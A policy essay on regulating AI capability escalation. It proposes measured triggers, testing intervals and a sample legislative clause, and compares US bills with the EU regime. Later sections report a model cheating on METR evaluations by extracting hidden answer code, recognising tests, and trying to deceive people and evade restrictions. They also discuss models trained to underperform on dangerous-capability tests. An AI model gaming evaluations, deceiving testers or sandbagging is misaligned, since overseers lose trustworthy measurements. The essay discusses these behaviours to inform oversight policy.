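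Now suppose a model attempts the math problems itself, a program checks the answers, and the company trains the model on its correct solutions. The improved model solves harder problems, and the company uses those solutions in the next round of training. This is a real feedback loop and, in a limited sense, AI training itself. Khanna presumably wants to exclude it, because he says the technology he would ban doesn't exist yet. His bill would need to state that exclusion, since a prosecutor could read the phrase to cover this kind of training.

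### Whether reporting can start before anyone agrees on a measure

Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that a duty to monitor recursive self-improvement can't bind anyone until there is a way to measure it. OpenAI's blueprint would assign the measurement to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing center, which would develop its methods with the companies it measures. Khan cites as a warning the law on reporting cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

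The objection is strongest against bans and caps. If honest experts can examine the same laboratory and disagree about whether its AI is improving itself, it would be unfair to imprison an engineer over the answer. A company could also choose the measure that made its research look least automated. For example, if agents led 5 percent of its projects but wrote 90 percent of its code, it could report only the first figure.

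Fist and colleagues accept most of this uncertainty. They think the evidence supports rapid progress toward fully automated research, but that it is less clear how much this would accelerate capabilities or cause severe risks. They still recommend giving the government and the public more information now. They think any policy should impose little burden, or be clearly useful, even if automated research turns out not to matter, a standard that reporting meets more easily than a ban.

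Even Khan thinks transparency reports are the part of OpenAI's plan that Congress could set up fastest, because companies already publish them and state law provides templates. A report can describe what a company is doing without measuring recursive self-improvement as a whole. If a developer reported that its research agents used 2 percent of its chips in January and 20 percent in June, and it counted the same way both times, officials would know that something important had changed, even if they hadn't agreed on a definition of recursive self-improvement.

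OpenAI wants CAISI to treat recursive self-improvement as an urgent priority and keep policymakers informed about it, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. In September, OpenAI proposed international technical standards with shared measures of progress, and rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review. It opposes fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely, but doesn't want the standards to become a licensing system, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

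House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, makes a broader objection. According to Common Dreams, he told CNN that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology to know its details. That is a reasonable argument against having Congress decide how a laboratory runs its experiments, but a poor one against reporting requirements, because the companies hold the information Congress would need to become better qualified.

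## What a rule aimed at capability escalation would require

Suppose Congress passed a law requiring only that developers strengthen their safeguards when their models become much more capable. The law would do almost nothing, because a developer could always say that its latest model was not *much* more capable. Eight additions would make it work. Researchers have proposed most of them. Where no proposer is named below, the argument for the addition is inferred from how the rule would fail without it.

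### Repairing the one-sentence law

The law needs to define "much more capable" by a measured quantity, or the meaning of the phrase will remain in dispute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without explaining how to measure them.

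Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a measure based on the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, with autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5, would score 8 × 10^25. The same model in a sandbox, with reach of 0.01, would score a fiftieth as much. Mehta sets a minimum for reach so that a powerful model in a sandbox never counts as harmless, which seems wise after the break-in at Hugging Face. But the formula measures autonomy and reach relative to the leading models, so an unchanged model would look safer whenever a competitor released a more autonomous one.

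A simpler measure is a model's time horizon on hacking tasks, meaning the length of task it can complete with a 50 percent success rate. The examples below use this measure, although task length is only a proxy for danger.

One measurement can't show a rise, so the law also needs a baseline and a testing interval. If a developer built its safeguards for a model that could complete 20-hour tasks, a score of 45 hours for the next model is a warning, but only if somebody recorded the earlier score. Mehta would match the interval to how fast capabilities double, which means weeks to a few quarters instead of the years that bank regulators use.

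Nobody knows how much a model has improved between tests, so the trigger for action has to be set below the dangerous level. Stelling and colleagues want safety margins for this reason. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the independent verification model, supports the FRONTIER Act and wants it to let officials press companies to fix gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent" (Fathom (2026)).

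The law must also cover training and internal use. Mehta points out that companies often use their most capable versions internally before releasing anything. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a risk assessment before a large training run and perhaps, eventually, government approval. To find secret runs, auditors could send cryptographic puzzles to random chips in a data center. A late response may mean that a chip is busy with an undeclared run, and the check does not require auditors to see the work itself.

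Congress should decide in advance what happens when a model reaches the trigger, because by then its developer has a new product to sell and officials are under pressure not to delay it. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded use phrases like "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development. The researchers prefer paired thresholds, which require a developer to pause if a risk indicator reaches one level and the safeguards have not reached a matching level.

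The consequence also has to apply when evaluators don't finish their tests on time. Under OpenAI's federal blueprint, Khan writes, a developer could release its model if the government's evaluators missed their deadline. An agency with too few staff to meet its deadlines would then not stop any releases. Anthropic has proposed a stronger arrangement, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail their tests.

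The thresholds must be able to both rise and fall, unlike the coverage thresholds in the FRONTIER Act. Mehta would tighten controls when capabilities surge and relax them in calmer periods. Khan warns that an agency can't change binding rules at will, because it must normally give notice, take public comments and explain its decision. Congress could reduce the delays this causes by putting a formula in the statute, so that the agency only has to publish a new number.

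An independent evaluator with enough access and staff has to do the measuring. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Mehta would weight testers' hours by their level of access, using placeholder ratios under which 500 hours with only a public interface count as 100 hours with the model's weights.

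Testing needn't require an enormous staff. If five developers each had two models, testing each model every three months would mean 40 tests a year. If each test took one team a month, four teams could do the work.

Finally, the law needs a condition for lifting the restriction. Otherwise a temporary restriction could become a permanent ban by default, and the developer would have little reason to spend money on better safeguards. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act does this well by requiring the Secretary to rescind an emergency order once the developer meets the order's criteria, and to answer within 14 days an application to lift it.

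### How far below the danger the trigger must be

Suppose a developer's safeguards can contain a model with a hacking time horizon of up to 160 hours, about a month of work. Call this the limit. The worst time for a model to reach the trigger is the day after a test. It then improves unmeasured until the next test, and may keep improving while the tester writes up the result and the developer responds. To keep the model under the limit throughout, the trigger can be no higher than:

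limit / 2^((testing interval + response time) / doubling time)

The table gives the highest safe trigger for a limit of 160 hours. It uses the doubling times of four months and 89 days estimated for general time horizons, and allows one more month for the response. The figures are illustrations, not estimates of the level at which hacking becomes dangerous.

| Testing interval | Same frequency as | Trigger, four-month doubling | Trigger, 89-day doubling |
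|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | FRONTIER Act's internal-use summaries | 80 hours | 62 hours |
| 6 months | Its minimum for IVO reports | 48 hours | 30 hours |
| 12 months | Its compliance audits | 17 hours | 7 hours |

A developer tested every three months could approach half the limit before having to stop, while one tested yearly would have to stop at about a tenth of the limit, or less than a twentieth if progress were faster. On METR's standard scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol already had a time horizon of about 11 hours for software tasks. If hacking horizons are similar, a yearly test with a 7-hour trigger would restrict models that are far below the limit. Frequent testing therefore benefits developers as well as the public.

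A slow response reduces the margin just as a long interval does. With a four-month doubling time, each extra month of delay requires a trigger about 16 percent lower.

The calculation also assumes that the tester's estimate is exact. When METR evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of the range was about 2.2 times the estimate. To allow for an error that large, the law could divide the 80-hour trigger by the same factor, giving about 37 hours. Or it could keep the trigger at 80 hours and compare it with the top of the range. The second option is better because more precise tests would then produce fewer false alarms, which would give developers a reason to pay for precision.

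### A sample clause

The clause below states the eight parts in plain words for one capability, hacking. No legislator has proposed it, and a real statute would need similar clauses for biology and automated AI research.

1. Before training a frontier model, the developer must register the planned run, the time horizon of its best existing model and the limit its safeguards can handle.
2. An independent tester with full access must measure the new model at least every three months from the start of training, at agreed points during training, and before any change to its tools or users. This applies even if only the developer uses the model. The tester must report within one month.
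3. If the top of the measured range reaches the trigger, or nobody carries out a required test, the developer must stop training the model and use it only for testing and repairs.
4. If the tester can't get a reliable result, the developer may not give the model to new users until a second test succeeds.
5. The restriction ends when the tester finds that safeguards with a higher limit work and the regulator agrees. The regulator has 14 days to decide.
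6. Every three months, the regulator must recalculate the trigger from the latest doubling time and raise or lower it.

The third item is harsh on a developer whose tester runs out of time, but it would give the whole industry a reason to lobby for the testers' funding.

### One model, from training to release

For example, a company might plan a six-month training run starting on January 1. Its best existing model has a time horizon of 24 hours, its safeguards have a limit of 160 hours, and the trigger is 80 hours.

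On April 1, the tester measures the half-trained model at 30 hours, with a range from 18 to 55. Training continues, and on July 1 the estimate is 48 hours, with a range from 25 to 95. The top of the range is now above the trigger, although the estimate isn't. The tester reports on July 31, and the company stops training and limits the model to testing and repairs. If the model kept improving at the expected rate during July, the top of its range would have reached about 113 hours, still well below the limit.

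The margin would have been enough even if the April result had been just below the trigger. If the top of the range had been 79 hours, it would have grown to about 133 hours by July 1 and 158 by the end of July.

The company now cuts its test agents off from the internet, improves its monitoring and offers the strongest hacking functions only to vetted security teams. In August, skilled human attackers working for the tester stand in for a more capable model and try to defeat these safeguards. They succeed once, and the company fixes the flaw. On September 10, the tester finds that the new safeguards can handle 320 hours. The regulator agrees on September 24, and the company releases the model, ending a restriction that lasted eight weeks.

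With a limit of 320 hours, the trigger rises to 160 hours. In November, the company wants to let the model run unattended for days. In the required test, the top of the upgraded model's range is 170 hours, which is above the trigger, so the company can either drop the upgrade or improve its safeguards again.

The trigger also moves when the pace of progress changes. With the original 160-hour limit, the trigger would fall from 80 hours to 62 if the doubling time shortened to 89 days, and rise to about 108 if it lengthened to seven months.

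The margin could still fail if a model improved suddenly. Doubling times describe successive frontier models, but a model can improve much faster within one training run. For example, the top of the range could triple from 79 hours to 237 between April and July, without a test in between. The clause therefore adds tests at agreed points during training, as the EU Code of Practice does. Mehta also pairs gradual adjustments with triggers that tighten controls immediately when a model fails a test for a dangerous ability.

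### How the present texts score

The table shows whether three American bills and the EU regime (the AI Act and its voluntary Code of Practice) include each part in some form. It does not rate how well the parts would work.

| Requirement | FRONTIER Act | S. 2938 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | EU regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Partly: large developers choose their own thresholds | Partly: government tests, but no pass mark | No: banned traits have no stated level | Partly: providers define their own capability tiers |
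| Baseline and interval | Partly: regular reports, but no baseline | No | Partly: monitoring at every stage, but no set interval | Partly: providers forecast progress and choose test points |
| Trigger below danger | No: emergency orders require an imminent risk | No | Yes: it bans precursor traits | Partly: providers describe a higher tier in advance |
| Training and internal use | Yes, for large developers | Partly: officials can demand data and weights, but the only ban is on deployment | Yes | Partly: doubtful for models a company never sells |
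| Consequence fixed in advance | No: the Secretary decides | No: only for refusing to cooperate | Yes: prohibition and penalties | No: the Commission decides |
| Thresholds move both ways | No: coverage thresholds can only rise | No: Congress must approve a change | Partly: yearly revision of the compute threshold, but a fixed ban | Yes, for the compute threshold |
| Independent checker | Partly: IVOs for very large developers only | Partly: strong access, but no new money | Partly: a department that doesn't exist yet | Partly: strong powers, but expertise still growing |
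| Condition for lifting | Yes | No | Partly: the pause can end, but the ban is permanent | No |

Sanders and Casar's bill has the most complete structure, but it doesn't specify a quantity to measure. It would attach prison sentences to traits that nobody has defined precisely. A developer couldn't shorten the bill's pause by improving its own safeguards.

S. 2938 scores worst, but its test results could provide the measurement the other bills need. Congress could reasonably combine its tests with the consequences in another bill.

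The FRONTIER Act is closer to a working rule than its three failures suggest. If new abilities make an IVO's earlier approval invalid, the IVO must tell the government and the developer within seven days. The developer then has seven days to describe what it will do, but the bill does not automatically restrict the model in the meantime. Congress could make the IVO's notice trigger a fixed restriction, let the Under Secretary lower thresholds as well as raise them, and require every large developer to use a common test. Trahan's planned power to order corrections would help with the first change, though an official would still have to decide to use it.

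The EU regime is strongest on forecasting and adjustment, but even a bad test result leads to no automatic restriction.

### When the testers can't agree on a number

The clause depends on a measurement, and measurements of the newest models can be very unreliable. In June 2026, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol its usual suite of more than 100 software tasks, which take a person from a few minutes to a day. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

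| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | Plausible range | Result with an 80-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below the trigger |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Top of the range far above the trigger |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure | Above the trigger and the 160-hour limit |

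Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the standard method made the model look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker than Claude Mythos. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

Experts' inability to tell 11 hours from 270 is a fair objection to a law that would stop a training run at 80 hours. Such a law would have to fix the scoring method in advance, because otherwise the developer would argue for the method in the first row and the regulator for the one in the last.

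METR's standard method makes sense for research, but it is a dangerous default for a law because a model can lower its score by cheating. In a hacking test, breaking into the test may even be evidence of that ability. But counting every cheat as a success would overstate what a model can do when there is no answer key to steal. Neither method is good enough when cheating is common, so the clause's fourth item treats such a result as unreliable and requires a second test, preferably after the testers fix the bugs.

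METR could still conclude from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. A regulator could use such evidence to decide how urgent a second test was. Under the clause, GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have faced a delay that appears unnecessary given METR's overall judgment. Such delays are a drawback of the rule, and they would be easier to justify for hacking or biology than for general software work.

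### Models that behave differently under test

More worryingly, a test result could look clean but be wrong because the model recognized the test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to deceive people or get around restrictions.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that this misbehavior was so obvious, because a company that catches clumsy deception may also catch something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, it might be safer or might have learned to avoid detection. METR says testing before release can't distinguish these possibilities without deep access to the company's internal systems.

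Besides a copy of the model, the tester in the clause should therefore see records of how the model behaves in ordinary internal work, where it has less reason to think it is being tested, and the written reasoning it produces before it acts. METR also praised OpenAI for not training the model on that reasoning, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. Even when the tester has all this access, regulators should be quicker to impose a restriction after a bad result than to relax safeguards after a good one.

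### Developers that aim for the number

Companies now advertise high scores, but under a rule aimed at capability escalation they would want low scores on tests of dangerous abilities. They could train a model to fail the particular tasks in a test even though it still had the underlying skill.

Testers can make this harder by keeping the tasks secret, replacing them often and using several measures. Mehta would also discount hours that testers spend repeating attacks others have already tried, so that a developer couldn't build a good record with repetitive testing. Mehta prefers trailing averages to a single sharp cutoff because they are harder to game, although an average alone would react too slowly to a sudden jump.

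If a company deliberately keeps its model's real hacking ability just below the trigger, the rule has worked. The problem is a model that can do 200 hours of hacking but scores 79. The best protection against this is a tester who is free to try something the developer didn't expect.

### Work that moves abroad

A company could try to avoid a strict American rule by training its models in another country. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer would limit this, because it covers any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce, regardless of where the training takes place. The definition would probably still cover an American company that rented a data center overseas, but probably not a foreign company with no American business.

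Belfield proposes letting countries import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency has certified their rules for frontier models. The concentrated supply chain makes this more practical, since many steps in it depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods that Belfield uses as a comparison has at least six manufacturers. But the plan depends on frontier models continuing to need huge concentrations of chips. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken the case for it.

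Chip controls also have loopholes. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address one that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers, according to Lau and colleagues. An international agreement would have to cover renting chips as well as buying them.

The sample clause gives companies less reason to leave than a permanent ban would. The imagined developer lost eight weeks, much less time than it would take to build a frontier data center in another country. Companies would have more reason to leave if restrictions regularly lasted a year, so the 14-day deadline and the testers' staffing affect whether the work stays under the rule, as well as how fairly developers are treated.
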